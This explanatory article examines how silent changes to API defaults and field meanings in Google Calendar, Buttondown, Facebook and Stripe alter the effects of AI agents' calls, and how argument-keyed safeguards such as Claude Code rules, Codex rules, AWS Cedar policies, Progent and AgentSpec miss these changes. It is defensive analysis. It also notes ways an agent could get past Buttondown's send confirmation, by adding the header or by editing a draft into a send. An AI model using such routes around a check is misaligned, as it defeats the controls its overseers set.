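# Silent changes to API defaults and field meanings, and how they alter the consequences of AI agents' actions

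## How an API call gets its meaning, and how agent safeguards read it

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A request carries arguments, which are named values such as a recipient or a date. If a request omits an argument, the service uses its own value, called the default. The effect of a call is what then happens in the world, such as an email going out or a card being charged. Providers revise their services constantly, and some revisions change the effect of a request that callers have been sending for years. Such a change is silent if the old request still succeeds with no error or warning. "Silent" refers only to the moment of the call. Many silent changes appear in a changelog beforehand, and several of the best-documented recent ones made calls safer.

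Silent changes affect ordinary programs as well as AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, and many of those calls send requests to a service. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, argue that asking a person to approve every call would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Developers therefore put automatic checks in front of the tools. A common kind looks at the tool's name and the arguments in the call, so it relies on the same arguments continuing to have the same effect.

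### One call, from the model to the effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to book room 4B for Tuesday at ten through a fictional booking service. The model's only information about the service is a tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a plain-English description and a schema listing the arguments. Many services supply these definitions over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that servers use to offer tools to AI agents. The model writes a call to `book_room`, with `room` set to "4B" and `start` set to Tuesday at 10:00. It leaves out `length` and `notify`, which the definition lists as optional.

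The model wrote only two arguments, the room and the start time, and ordinary code adds the rest. The tool's wrapper, a small program that turns the call into something the service accepts, adds a length of 60 minutes because its author thought an hour was usual. The wrapper passes the request to a client library, which adds credentials and the version of the API. The resulting HTTP request specifies a room, a start time and a length, but not whether to notify anyone. The service therefore applies its own default and emails all forty people who work on the floor. It also bills the booking to whichever department's cost centre an administrator once chose for the account.

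A default can exist at any of these layers, and different people control them. The layer nearest the user is the model's own habit. If a model nearly always writes the same value for an optional argument, or nearly always omits it, that habit works as a default although nobody set it. The evidence on this layer is thin. The tianpan.co blog post *The Tool Schema You Changed Without Telling the Agent* describes how tool definitions reach the model as prompt text, and how a model can keep using an old field name after a backend team renames the field. The mechanism is plausible, but the post reports no measurements.

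When one layer sets a value for an argument, the defaults for that argument in lower layers don't apply. The wrapper set the length to 60, so the service's default length was never used, and changing that default would not affect this agent's bookings. If the wrapper's author deletes the line that sets 60, the service's default will apply, and the agent's bookings may change length even though neither the model nor the service has changed.

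The best public description of the layers inside a service comes from Kubernetes, the open-source system for running software containers across many machines. Its guide for developers changing the API traces a request to create a pod, a group of containers that run together. The user sends the request to an address that names an API version. The server parses the body into that version's structure and applies that version's default values. It then converts the result into an internal form, validates it, and converts it again for storage. Because the defaults belong to the version, two versions could in principle fill in the same missing field differently, but the guide requires new fields to have equivalent defaults in every supported version.

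The server applies defaults again when it reads an object from storage, so a default that a developer adds today can reach objects that users stored last year. The guide also stresses the difference between a missing argument and one set to zero. For example, a pod has a grace period, which is the time it gets to shut down cleanly. Setting the grace period to zero gives the pod zero seconds, while leaving it out lets the system pick a value.

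Some defaults are visible in the published schema. Kubernetes' *KEP-575*, a design proposal, let people who extend the system declare a default next to its field, so that a reader can see that an omitted `foo` will become "abc". Defaults that depend on values the server has to compute are not visible there, and Kubernetes' *KEP-1929*, a later proposal for declaring more defaults in the schema, left the older mechanism in place for them. Other defaults come from how an administrator has configured the installation. GoLinuxCloud's *Mutating and Validating Admission Webhooks in Operators*, a tutorial, gives the example of a request that names no storage class (the type of disk to use) and so gets the cluster's default one. The same request can therefore have different results in different clusters. The cost centre in the booking example is likewise an account setting that does not appear in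 the request.

### Three kinds of change

A provider can alter the effect of an unchanged request in three ways, which the booking service can illustrate in a line each:

- An added field: the service introduces `notify`, and a booking that does not mention it now emails the whole floor.
- A changed default: `notify` has existed for years, and omitting it used to mean "nobody" but now means "everybody".
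- A reinterpreted field: `notify: "team"` used to reach the people in the meeting and now reaches the department.

An added field or a changed default alters how the service fills in a value that the request leaves out. When a service reinterprets a field, it gives a new meaning to a value that the request states explicitly. The field's name and accepted values stay the same, so a person comparing today's request with last year's would find them identical.

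An added field does no harm if its default reproduces the old behaviour. Under the Kubernetes guide, developers may generally add a field without issuing a new version of the API, but they must choose a default under which older calls behave as before. In the guide's example, somebody adds a width to an object that has a height, and clients that have never heard of width must be able to carry on as though it did not exist. The guide classes changes to the meaning of default values or the interpretation of existing fields as incompatible. It allows exceptions in extreme cases, and names security problems and obvious bugs, so a provider may have changed a default to protect callers.

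These are one project's rules, and other providers define breaking changes differently. A change is usually called breaking if the provider thinks it could break existing callers, and the provider then announces it or puts it in a new version. Some providers also offer version pinning, which keeps a caller's requests on one dated version of the API. Both practices depend on the provider's judgement of what counts as breaking. That judgement is easiest when the change causes errors. If the booking service made `notify` compulsory, every old request would fail, and the people running the agent would find out the same day. A new optional field with a bad default produces no error, and whether the provider calls it breaking depends on whether anybody there thought about the callers who would leave it out.

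### What argument-keyed safeguards look at

An argument-keyed safeguard is a rule that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's call based on the tool name and the arguments written in the call. Escalating usually means stopping to ask a person. Such rules are familiar from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine.

Anthropic documents three types of rule for its coding agent, Claude Code. Allow rules let a call run without a prompt, ask rules make the program request confirmation, and deny rules block the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A sample settings file from Anthropic allows the command that runs a project's tests and denies any command that begins with `curl`, a program for fetching data from the network. The program enforces these rules itself, so they apply regardless of what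 the model has read or concluded.

Some rules go down to a single argument. This one comes from Anthropic's documentation:

`Agent(model:*)`

The Agent tool starts a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the work, and the `model` argument names the language model for it. The asterisk stands for any value, so as a deny rule this line blocks every call that names a model. It does not match a call that leaves `model` unset, as the documentation states, although that call also starts a subagent. The rule matches the literal text of the call, before any normalization, so a rule for the short name `opus` does not match the same model under its full identifier. It covers only one top-level argument of one tool, and it does not match values nested inside an object or values the software later supplies for an argument missing from the call.

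Anthropic does not let users write allow rules in this form, reasoning that one acceptable value would not show that the whole call is safe. Rules are even less precise for MCP tools, which connect many outside services to the agent. A settings file can name the tool or its server but not an argument, so a user who wants to match an argument has to pass a deny rule on the command line. Users who need more control can write a hook, a program that inspects each call before it runs.

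OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies a similar idea to shell commands. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a `prefix_rule` that compares the start of a command's argument list with a pattern and then allows the command, prompts the user or forbids it. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, does not match if there is an option between `pr` and `view`. By default, a rule that doesn't specify a decision allows the command. For tools from outside services, Codex also checks the tool's definition. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call always needs approval if the definition labels the tool as destructive. The tool's supplier writes that label, so the check is reliable only if the supplier labels the tool accurately.

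The same approach has reached business software, where the calls move money. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows how to build a refund tool behind a gateway. The gateway checks each call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and refuses any call that no rule permits. The tutorial's rule permits a refund if the `amount` in the call is below 1000, so a test refund of 500 goes through and one of 2000 does not. The tool's description specifies that the amount is in dollars, but the rule compares only the integers and does not use the description.

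According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, such a rule can refer only to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the input arguments listed in the tool's definition, unless it is combined with a separate guardrails feature that also makes the tool's output available. A rule can still check whether an argument is missing. For example, one in AWS's *Common policy patterns* permits an order only if the call contains a shipping address, so the agent must state an argument that the service would otherwise treat as optional.

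Academic work has given these rules a formal definition, and Progent's is the cleanest. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent issues a call *c*, the policy *P* looks up the rules for that tool, tries the forbid rules before the allow rules, and blocks the call if nothing matches. Writing *P*(*c*) for the outcome, Shi and colleagues define the agent's permissions as

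*A*(*P*) = { *c* | *P*(*c*) = *c* },

the set of calls that the policy returns unaltered. In their running example the agent may send a Slack message if the recipient is `alice`, and has no permission to send email at all. A language model drafts the policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the work goes on. A solver then checks each update from *P* to *P*′. If *A*(*P*′) is contained in *A*(*P*), the update only narrows the permissions and takes effect at once; anything else needs approval. Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow.

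This is a strong guarantee about calls. Each element of *A*(*P*) is a tool name with its argument values. The call's effects are modelled separately, as part of the environment, which receives the call after the policy has allowed it. Shi and colleagues chose to control tool calls because all of an agent's external effects pass through them, and because names and typed arguments are far easier to check than a model's reasoning. They designed the method to stop attackers who plant instructions in emails or web pages that the agent will read. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the method cut the share that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%, even though the experimenters had every request for wider permissions approved automatically. The attacks did not involve a service changing its own behaviour, so neither figure measures how well the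 method handles such changes.

A later paper, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), reviews the method and identifies policy quality as a main limitation. The guarantees hold only as far as the policies are correct and complete, and people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a broader kind of rule that is only partly "argument-keyed". Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In the paper's example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The recipient's name in the call doesn't show whether that person is family, so the rule's author has to supply a function that finds out. Such functions can use the user's request and the agent's history as well as the planned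 action. In tests on risky coding tasks, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. A household robot under similar rules carried out none of the hazardous instructions, but its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

An AgentSpec rule's coverage depends on what its author thought to look up. For example, the robot's rule against pouring liquid on the wrong things uses a list of objects that may get wet. AgentSpec can also intervene after an action has returned a result, which is later than Progent applies its policy, but by then the transfer has gone through.

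## Calls that begin to notify people: Google Calendar's "do not send" option

In the booking example, the service widened the meaning of `notify: "team"` without changing the text. Google appears to have made a real change of this kind in October 2018, to the meaning of `false` in a Google Calendar argument that controls whether guests get an email.

When someone edits a meeting in Google Calendar, they can choose whether to notify the guests. Google (2018) announced on 2 October that "Don't send" would now apply only to guests who use Google Calendar. Guests on other systems, such as Outlook, would get an email every time somebody created, updated or deleted an event. Organisations on Google's faster release track got the change first, and the others were due to get it two weeks later.

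Google had a good reason for the change, since it can directly update a guest's copy of an event on another Google calendar but not on a calendar that another company runs. For those outside guests, it sends an email with an ICS file attached, a small text file from which the guest's calendar program reads the new details. An Outlook guest's calendar therefore depends on the email for the update, and suppressing it can leave the old time in place. Google acknowledged that outside guests had sometimes had outdated information, and said customers had widely requested the change. Google's current help page, *Invite people to your Calendar event*, describes the same difference between Google and outside guests. A Google guest's calendar normally updates without an email, unless the guest has chosen not to add events automatically.

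### What `false` did before and after

Programs make the same choice through an argument in the request. *Calendar API . events*, an older description of Google's Python library, lists only one such argument, `sendNotifications`, which defaults to false. For a deletion, the argument determines "whether to send notifications about the deletion of the event", and the description mentions no exceptions. It also lacks the video conference field that Google introduced in July 2017, so it probably describes the API before then.

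A forum post from that older period, *google calendar invite notifications*, fits this description. A user of Zoho's automation software had created an event that appeared on the calendar but produced no email. The user was worried about guests outside the organisation, and quoted Google's instruction to set `sendNotifications` to true if guests should get an email.

The current reference, Google's *Events*, marks `sendNotifications` as deprecated, which means that Google still accepts it but advises callers to use something else. The default is still false. The description now includes a caveat that "some emails might still be sent" even if the caller sets the value to false, without specifying which emails. The recommended replacement is `sendUpdates`, which takes three values:

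- `all` notifies every guest.
- `externalOnly` notifies only the guests who do not use Google Calendar.
- `none` notifies nobody.

`false` most likely used to mean no emails at all and now has the effect of `externalOnly`. This is an inference from the 2018 announcement, which limited "Don't send" to Google guests and mentioned supporting changes to the API, and from the caveat in the reference. It could be wrong, because the announcement is mostly about the choice a person makes on screen, and the caveat may be a general disclaimer, since Google attaches a similar one to `sendUpdates` on the page about creating an event. That page also gives the default of `sendUpdates` as "false", which is not one of the parameter's three values, so a developer can't tell from it what happens if a call omits both arguments. A test with one outside guest would show what `false` does today, but not what it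 did in September 2018.

A developer who followed the release notes would have had little warning. Google filed the 2 October entry under "Feature" and described the three new options without mentioning `sendNotifications`. Seven weeks later, it announced under "Change" that from January 2019 the calendar would ignore text-message reminders, though calls that set them would still succeed. That change was also silent, though it meant fewer messages, and the entry made clear exactly which calls it affected. Version pinning would not have helped with the October change, because the API was at version 3 before and after it.

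### The cost of sending nothing

A caller who wants no emails sent can now ask for `none`. In its October release note, Google suggested this for migrations, when a company copies thousands of old events into a new calendar and doesn't want to send an invitation for each.

Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, a reference page for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET platform, warns that with `none`, events may fail to reach external calendars and some users may lose events altogether. Google advises callers to use a separate import request for migrations. Its general reference page on changing an event repeats this advice but not the warning, and the page on creating an event has neither. A developer who reads only the page on creating an event will learn that `none` sends no notifications, and might reasonably take it for the cautious choice.

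The warning follows from how outside calendars get their updates. If the email carries the new time, a setting that stops the email also stops the new time from reaching the calendar. None of the three values updates an Outlook calendar without sending an email.

### One meeting with five guests

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Three guests are colleagues who use Google Calendar, and two are clients who use Outlook. The user wants to phone the clients before they hear about the new date, so the agent's developer has added an argument-keyed safeguard that allows a change to an event only if the call contains `sendNotifications=false`.

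| Argument in the call | Who gets an email | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `sendNotifications=false`, before the change | Nobody (inferred) | Allow |
| `sendNotifications=false`, now | The two clients (inferred) | Allow |
| Neither argument, now | Probably the two clients, if the default of false applies | Block |
| `sendNotifications=true` | All five | Block |
| `sendUpdates=all` | All five | Block |
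| `sendUpdates=externalOnly` | The two clients | Block |
| `sendUpdates=none` | Nobody | Block |

The rule allows `sendNotifications=false` both before and after the change, because the text of the call is the same. As a result, the agent can now email the two clients the user wanted to phone first. If the agent tries three dates before settling on one, each client may get three emails. The rule also blocks `sendUpdates=none`, the only setting in the table that now prevents all emails about the move, because that call lacks the required argument.

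The rule would also allow a call that contains both `sendNotifications=false` and `sendUpdates=all`, because the required argument is present. Google's reference does not specify which of the two takes precedence. The rule's author could not have closed this gap before October 2018.

One common precaution is to make the agent state every important argument, as the AWS rule about shipping addresses does. This protects the caller when a provider changes a default, but it does not help here. The agent stated its choice in full, and the same statement came to permit emails that it had previously prevented. (Knight Capital's trading flag and Google's API keys, which a later section covers, also kept their form while their meaning changed.)

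The developer could rewrite the rule to require `sendUpdates=none`. The clients would get no email, but their calendars might still show Tuesday, and the agent would have to make sure somebody told them. Which outcome is worse depends on the meeting. A rule that treats every email as harm doesn't account for the wasted journeys that Google's change probably spared many people.

### Other changes in who gets an email

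In June 2024, Google (2024) began a trial that labels emails meant only to keep other calendars in sync. Google's *Now generally available* (2025) describes the final version, which sends more of these emails when somebody changes a recurring event. Google expected guests to see less clutter because they can filter the labelled messages. But an agent that moves a weekly meeting may now cause more emails to outside guests than the same call did in 2023.

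Sometimes the effect changes by accident. In a Zapier community thread, *Email to all attendees each time a new attendee is added* (2024), a user described an automation that added each person who registered for an online event to a shared calendar entry. It worked for a few weeks, but then every new registration began to trigger an email to everyone who had registered earlier, several times a day. A reply attributed this to a bug at Google, fixed on 1 February 2024. Another forum thread, *Bug?*, reports similar emails to every existing guest even though the wording on Google's screen indicated that they would not be sent. Reading every changelog would not have warned a team about a bug like this, because changelogs can't announce bugs in advance.

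The evidence on `none` is weaker. In *How can I prevent Google Calendar from sending updated invitations*, a user reports that `sendUpdates=none` did not stop the emails. The post doesn't show the request, and a mistake in the automation could explain the result just as well as a fault at Google.

Other changes to Google Calendar were careful or protective. In September 2020 Google stopped automatically adding a video conference to events created by programs, to prevent unintended conferences. In August 2026 it introduced a setting that lets organisers turn off the emails they get when guests reply (*Suppress email responses to calendar invitations and updates*, 2026). The setting is on by default, so organisers who don't know about it still get those emails. If an organiser turns it off, replies from guests on Outlook and similar systems no longer appear on the event, which matches the warning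 about `none`.

### How a wrapper changes the meaning again

Many agents reach a calendar through another company's software. Nylas, for example, sells developers a single API that works with Google, Microsoft and Apple calendars. Its `notify_participants` argument can be true or false. According to a reply in the Nylas forum thread *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, the API translates true into Google's `sendUpdates=all` and false into `sendUpdates=none`. It has no equivalent of `externalOnly`.

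In the five-guest example, no one would therefore get an email with `notify_participants=false`, and the outside clients' calendars might still show Tuesday. If the agent instead sent the similarly named `sendNotifications=false` straight to Google, the clients would probably get both the email and the new date.

The result also depends on which calendar provider the user has connected. Nylas' *Create an event* explains that Microsoft always emails participants about changes, so setting `notify_participants=false` on a Microsoft account returns an error. Apple's iCloud ignores the argument and sends its notifications anyway. A rule that requires `notify_participants=false` would allow the call on Google, Microsoft and iCloud. The error on a Microsoft account tells the agent that it can't make the change quietly, but on iCloud the call succeeds even though notifications go out.

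The forum thread also shows that these effects are hard to establish from descriptions alone. The person who replied suggested that with `true`, Google guests would usually get only a calendar notification and no email. The questioner then sent test invitations in every combination of a company Google account and an ordinary Gmail account, and all four tests produced emails with ICS files. The questioner settled for `false` and gave up on supporting other calendar systems.

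Nylas also changed its default. According to a release note from 17 December 2021 (Nylas, 2021), `notify_participants` now defaults to true for calendar events. The note doesn't give the earlier default, but it was presumably false. If so, programs that omitted the argument began emailing guests that day. A rule requiring programs to pass false explicitly when guests shouldn't be notified would have helped, at least for Google accounts.

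Agent tools add their own defaults. Agno's *Automate attendee communications in Google Calendar workflows* (2025) announced that the calendar tool in Agno, a framework for building agents, could now notify guests when an agent creates, changes or deletes an event. The announcement doesn't say whether notifications are on by default, so a team can't tell from it whether upgrading would cause their agent to start notifying guests.

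Google's own MCP server for Calendar, released as a preview in April 2026, has a different default from its API. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists an optional argument called `notificationLevel`, with the values `NONE`, `EXTERNAL_ONLY` and `ALL`. If an agent omits it when creating or changing an event, the documented default is `ALL`. If a developer moved the five-guest agent from the API to this server and left notifications unspecified in both, the agent would go from emailing probably two people to emailing all five. The old rule would also have to change, because the new tool has no `sendNotifications` argument.

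The labels on the tool for changing events don't show that it emails every guest by default, including guests at other companies. Google marks the tool as neither destructive nor "open world", and defines a tool without the open-world label as one that can interact only with internal entities. Google may regard the calendar as a closed system, unlike a web search, its example of an open-world tool. It notes that most client programs treat such labels as untrusted, though they may use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a program used them that way here, the labels would give it no reason to ask before emailing the two clients.

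## Calls that publish when a field is left out: Buttondown's newsletters and Facebook's audience setting

Google changed the calendar's notifications without issuing a new version of its API. In March 2026, Buttondown, a service for sending email newsletters, instead put a safer default into a new dated version of its API and left the older versions unchanged. The same request can therefore save a private draft under the new version and email every subscriber under an older one.

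### What an omitted `status` does

A program creates an email in Buttondown by sending a POST request to `/v1/emails`. The `status` field determines what happens next. Buttondown describes a `draft` as visible only to the newsletter's author, and an `about_to_send` email as queued to go out within a few minutes. For years, a request that omitted `status` got `about_to_send`. Duke (2026) explains in *Safer defaults for the email creation API* that Buttondown had assumed programs created emails in order to send them. The default surprised people, because a quick test request could send an email to their whole list.

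Other defaults widened the email's audience. In Buttondown's machine-readable specification, the subject is the only required field. If a request has no `filters`, the email goes to all subscribers, and the default archive setting also makes it visible to everyone on the web.

Version 2026-04-01 changes what happens when a program creates an email:

1. If the request omits `status`, Buttondown saves a draft and reports success.
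2. If the request contains `status: "about_to_send"` and the API key has never confirmed a send, Buttondown returns an error with the code `sending_requires_confirmation`.
3. If the program repeats that request with the header `X-Buttondown-Live-Dangerously: true`, the email goes out. (A header is a named value that travels alongside the body of a request.)
4. Later requests with `about_to_send` on the same key go out without the header.

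Only the new default fails silently. A caller who relied on the old one and moves to the new version gets a success response even though nobody receives the newsletter. That could matter for an urgent notice, but the author can still send the draft later, whereas nobody can take back an email that has reached its readers.

Each key needs its own confirmation, so a newsletter with three keys needs three. The confirmation doesn't apply to PATCH requests, which edit an existing email, so a program can create a draft and then change its status to `about_to_send` without supplying the header. Buttondown points out that the author then has a few minutes to undo this by changing the status back.

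The confirmation therefore protects against accidents more than against an agent trying to finish a task. Any program that holds the key can add the header, and an agent that gets the error might add it, or might create a draft and edit it instead. If a person has already confirmed the key by sending one newsletter from a script, an agent using that key will not get the error.

### Which version answers the request

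According to *How Buttondown's API versioning works* (Duke, 2026), Buttondown uses the API version named in the request's `X-API-Version` header, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the version attached to the API key when the key was created, or the latest version if the key has none.

Buttondown modelled this versioning system on the one at Stripe, a payments company where version-dependent defaults affect what customers pay. In *API versioning*, Duke (2024) announced that everyone who had already used Buttondown's API would stay on the older of two versions and new accounts would get the newer one. Duke promised that existing code would be safe in perpetuity. The promise covers the old default, so a program written in 2024 that omits `status` still sends the newsletter. Buttondown's *Updates from March* confirms that the new default does not affect callers who haven't explicitly moved to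 the new version.

Most changes between Buttondown's API versions affect only format. If an older caller uses an old field name, Buttondown renames the field in the request and restores the old name in the response. This kind of translation doesn't work when the operation itself changes, so in those cases the code that handles the request checks the version to decide what to do. Duke gives the example of deleting a subscriber, which used to mark the person as unsubscribed and now removes the record.

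The sources disagree about where the version is stored. Buttondown's official documentation, *API versioning*, describes it as a setting of the newsletter, not the key. If Duke's description is right, a new key starts on the latest version, and a request that omits `status` creates a draft. If the documentation is right, the new key inherits the newsletter's older version, and the same request still sends the email.

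A developer can avoid the question by naming a version in every request, since the header takes priority on both accounts. But a wrapper copied from old sample code may name 2026-01-01, which would presumably bring back the old default even on a new key. The model does not write this header, and a rule that checks only the tool's arguments would not catch it.

Pinning a version also doesn't prevent every change. In May 2026, Buttondown renamed a parameter without issuing a new version because it considered the endpoint niche and thought it unlikely that anyone relied on the name.

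### One request on three keys

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to prepare a newsletter about new prices, which the owner will read before it goes out. The agent creates the email with this request body:

`{"subject": "New prices", "body": "Our prices change on 1 May."}`

The developer knows that the value `about_to_send` sends an email, and has added a rule that blocks any call containing `status: "about_to_send"`. The table follows Duke's description, in which each key has its own version. Its last column shows what Buttondown would do with the request if the rule didn't exist.

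| Key | `status` in the request | Verdict of the rule | Effect without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old key, older version | Omitted | Allow | Emails all subscribers |
| Old key, with a header naming 2026-04-01 | Omitted | Allow | Saves a draft |
| New key, on 2026-04-01 | Omitted | Allow | Saves a draft |
| Old key, older version | `about_to_send` | Block | Emails all subscribers |
| New key, before any confirmed send | `about_to_send` | Block | Returns an error |
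| New key, after a confirmed send | `about_to_send` | Block | Emails all subscribers |

The rule allows the agent's request on all three keys because the body doesn't contain `about_to_send`. On the old key, the email about the prices goes to every subscriber before the owner has read it.

A test could easily hide this. Suppose the developer creates a new key for testing and has the agent prepare fifty newsletters, none with a `status`. The rule allows all fifty calls, but Buttondown's new default saves the emails as drafts, so the developer wrongly concludes that the rule works. When the agent moves to the shop's old key, its first newsletter goes to the whole list. Repeating the test with the rule switched off would have exposed the mistake, because all fifty emails would still have been saved as drafts.

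Testing with an explicit `about_to_send` can also mislead. If a typo in the rule lets the call through, Buttondown still returns an error when the key has never confirmed a send, and no email goes out. The tester might not notice that Buttondown, rather than the rule, blocked the call. Once somebody confirms the key, the same call will get past the faulty rule and email everyone.

A better rule would let the agent create an email only if the request contains `status: "draft"`. This works for every key in the table because `draft` has kept its meaning across the versions, unlike `false` in the calendar case, which apparently changed. The rule would also block a request that misnames the field, such as one with `state: "draft"`. The specification for new emails doesn't forbid unknown fields, so Buttondown may ignore `state` and treat `status` as missing.

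The developer would still have to cover other ways of sending. Buttondown's *Scheduling emails via the API* shows a request with the status `scheduled` and a `publish_date`, which the original rule would allow. The rule also needs to apply to the tool that edits emails, or the agent could create a permitted draft and send it with a second call.

### Permissions, documentation and agent tools

Since January 2026, Buttondown's customers have been able to create API keys without permission to send. Such a key should be safer than a rule about a request's arguments, because Buttondown checks the permission whatever the request contains. But Buttondown's *Changelog* for 25 October 2026 reports that these keys could still send through `POST /v1/emails`. Buttondown already blocked them from sending by editing or publishing an email, and it now blocks this route too.

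The entry lists the requests the fix covers, including one that omits `status` on an API version before 2026-04-01. So before the fix, the shop's agent could have emailed the whole mailing list with a key that was not supposed to allow sending. The entry does not give the date the gap appeared.

Developers looking up the current default would have found conflicting answers. A copy of Buttondown's specification that already lists version 2026-04-01 and the new error code still gives `about_to_send` as the default for `status`. If a developer generates a tool definition from that copy, the agent will learn the old default, but calls made with a key on the new version will use the new one. The official table of versions describes 2026-04-01 only as a change to automation timing. The feed of API changes has no entries between 26 February and 22 April 2026, although Buttondown announced the new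 default on its blog and in its March newsletter.

In February 2026, before the new version, Buttondown began accepting the confirmation header as a way past two unrelated checks, one on uploading SVG images and one on emails that begin with a block of settings. A developer might have added the header to every request to get past one of those checks. If the developer then moved to version 2026-04-01, the header would presumably also count as consent to send, so the confirmation error would never appear.

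Tools built for agents can separate drafting from sending more clearly than the API does. *Buttondown MCP Server*, by dgalarza, has separate `create_draft` and `send_draft` tools, so a rule can block sending by tool name. The protection depends on whether the code behind `create_draft` sets the email's status or leaves it to the API's default. Zapier's *Buttondown MCP* lists both "Create Draft" and "Create Email", but its only description of the second is "Creates an email." Neither a model nor a person writing a rule can tell from that description whether the tool also sends the email.

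### A web form that suggested "Public"

Before Buttondown deliberately made its default safer, Facebook had accidentally made one more dangerous, in a web form meant for people. Facebook's form for writing a post includes an audience selector, which determines who can see the post. KQED's *Facebook to users you may want to update your privacy settings again* (2018) explains that the selector normally keeps the audience the user chose for the previous post. In May 2018, a bug set it to public for about 14 million users.

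The bug came from work on a new way to feature items, such as a photo, on a user's profile. Featured items are public, and the software also set the suggested audience for all new posts to public, according to a statement by Erin Egan, then Facebook's chief privacy officer, carried in IT Pro's *14 million Facebook users 'may have had their private posts shared publicly'*. MPR News' *Facebook made some private posts public for as many as 14 million* (2018) reports that this happened even to people who had restricted their earlier posts to friends.

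Reports differ on how long the bug lasted. KQED gives 18 to 22 May. DW's *Facebook apologizes for privacy 'bug'* (2018) gives 18 to 27 May, and reports that Facebook identified the problem on 22 May but took five more days to reset the audience of the affected posts. Facebook disclosed the bug on 7 June and began notifying the people affected.

The 14 million figure counts users who may have got the wrong suggestion. The number of private posts that strangers could read was probably smaller, because some people will have noticed the setting and others will have wanted a public post anyway. In the longer statement printed in Engadget's *Facebook notifies 14M users of a bug affecting their posts’ default privacy* (2018), Egan stressed that earlier posts were unaffected and that people could still choose their audience. Kelleher (2018) notes in *Facebook Flub of the Day* that those who noticed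 could return the setting to private.

The same kind of bug would affect an AI agent that uses a web page by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Suppose an agent posts a family's news for friends once a week by clicking on the text box, typing the news and clicking the button to post. During the bug, the same actions would have published the news to everyone. A safeguard that reads the tool names and arguments would receive two clicks and some text, as it did the week before.

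With Buttondown, the developer could require the agent to state `status: "draft"`, but a click on Facebook's website has no audience argument to require. A user also cannot normally pin an old version of a web page, because the site serves the current one.

One advantage of the web form over an API is that it shows the suggested audience before the post goes out. An agent that checks the selector every time can notice "Public" and change it, and a separate program that inspects the same screenshot could stop the click. An agent that repeats a recorded sequence of clicks would miss the setting.

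Checking the audience setting before every post is worthwhile even when Facebook's software works as intended. The selector normally keeps the last choice, so if a user makes a public post in the morning, the agent's post that afternoon may be public too.

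## Calls that charge different amounts: Stripe's invoices and subscriptions, and Snowflake's volumes

Stripe, the payments company whose versioning Buttondown copied, has also introduced new defaults in dated versions of its API. Three of them affect how much a business's customers pay or when they pay. These defaults apply to requests to create an invoice or start a subscription, which a billing agent might send every day.

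### Invoices that stay in draft or come out empty

Suppose a design studio's agent bills a client 200 dollars for a logo and 50 for a banner. The agent records each job in Stripe as an invoice item, which stays pending until an invoice includes it. It then creates a one-off invoice (one that doesn't belong to a subscription) by sending a request that contains only the client's ID.

Every invoice starts as a draft. The `auto_advance` argument determines whether Stripe then finalises the invoice and tries to collect the money automatically. Before version 2018-11-08, Stripe did this for a one-off invoice if the request omitted the argument, so the client would be billed 250 dollars with no further action by the studio. That version changed the default to false. Stripe's *One-off Invoices no longer automatically collect payment by default* describes the change as giving businesses more time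 to review an invoice. The same request now leaves the invoice as a draft, so a studio that relied on the old default isn't paid until someone finalises it.

Since version 2022-08-01, Stripe has left pending items off a new invoice if the request omits `pending_invoice_items_behavior`, which now defaults to `exclude`. Stripe used to include them automatically. The studio's agent therefore gets a draft without the logo or the banner. Both stay pending and could appear on a later invoice.

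| Version that answers the request | Items on the invoice | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018-11-08 | Logo and banner | Stripe tries to collect 250 dollars |
| From 2018-11-08, before 2022-08-01 | Logo and banner | The invoice waits as a draft |
| 2022-08-01 or later | None | The empty invoice waits as a draft |

The same version dropped `include_and_require`, according to Stripe's *Removes the include_and_require value when creating invoices*. A program that passes this value presumably gets an error, but one that omits the argument gets a success response and an empty invoice.

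Both new defaults protect the client from an unexpected charge but can leave the studio unpaid. If an agent tries to fix the empty invoice by adding the two jobs again as new items, the old items will still be pending, and the client may eventually get a bill for both sets.

The request that creates the invoice contains no amount, so a rule like the AWS one that caps refunds at 1000 would have nothing to compare with its limit. The developer would have to apply the cap where the agent records the items, or check the total after Stripe puts the invoice together.

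Stripe's entry on `auto_advance` also lists its libraries for seven programming languages and marks each as unaffected. This probably means that the libraries' code did not need to change. Stripe applies the default on its servers, so a program that uses the Ruby library gets the new behaviour once its requests use the new API version.

### A plan change under classic and flexible billing

Stripe's *Adds billing mode* introduced the `billing_mode` argument for subscriptions in a preview version in April 2025. At the general release in June, Stripe (2025) gave it a default of `classic`, which kept existing behaviour, as the Kubernetes guide requires of a new field.

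Stripe then changed the default to `flexible`, first for preview users in August, as announced in *Makes flexible billing mode the default for new subscriptions* (2025). It later extended the change to everyone whose requests use version 2025-09-30.clover or later, in a second entry with the same title. Requests on older versions still create classic subscriptions. Stripe classes the new default as a breaking change because the two modes calculate invoices differently.

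The largest differences are in prorations, the partial charges and credits that Stripe makes when a customer changes plan during a billing period. If a customer moves from a 10-dollar plan to a 20-dollar plan halfway through the month, Stripe credits 5 dollars for the unused half of the old plan and charges 10 dollars for half a month of the new one, so the customer owes 5 dollars more.

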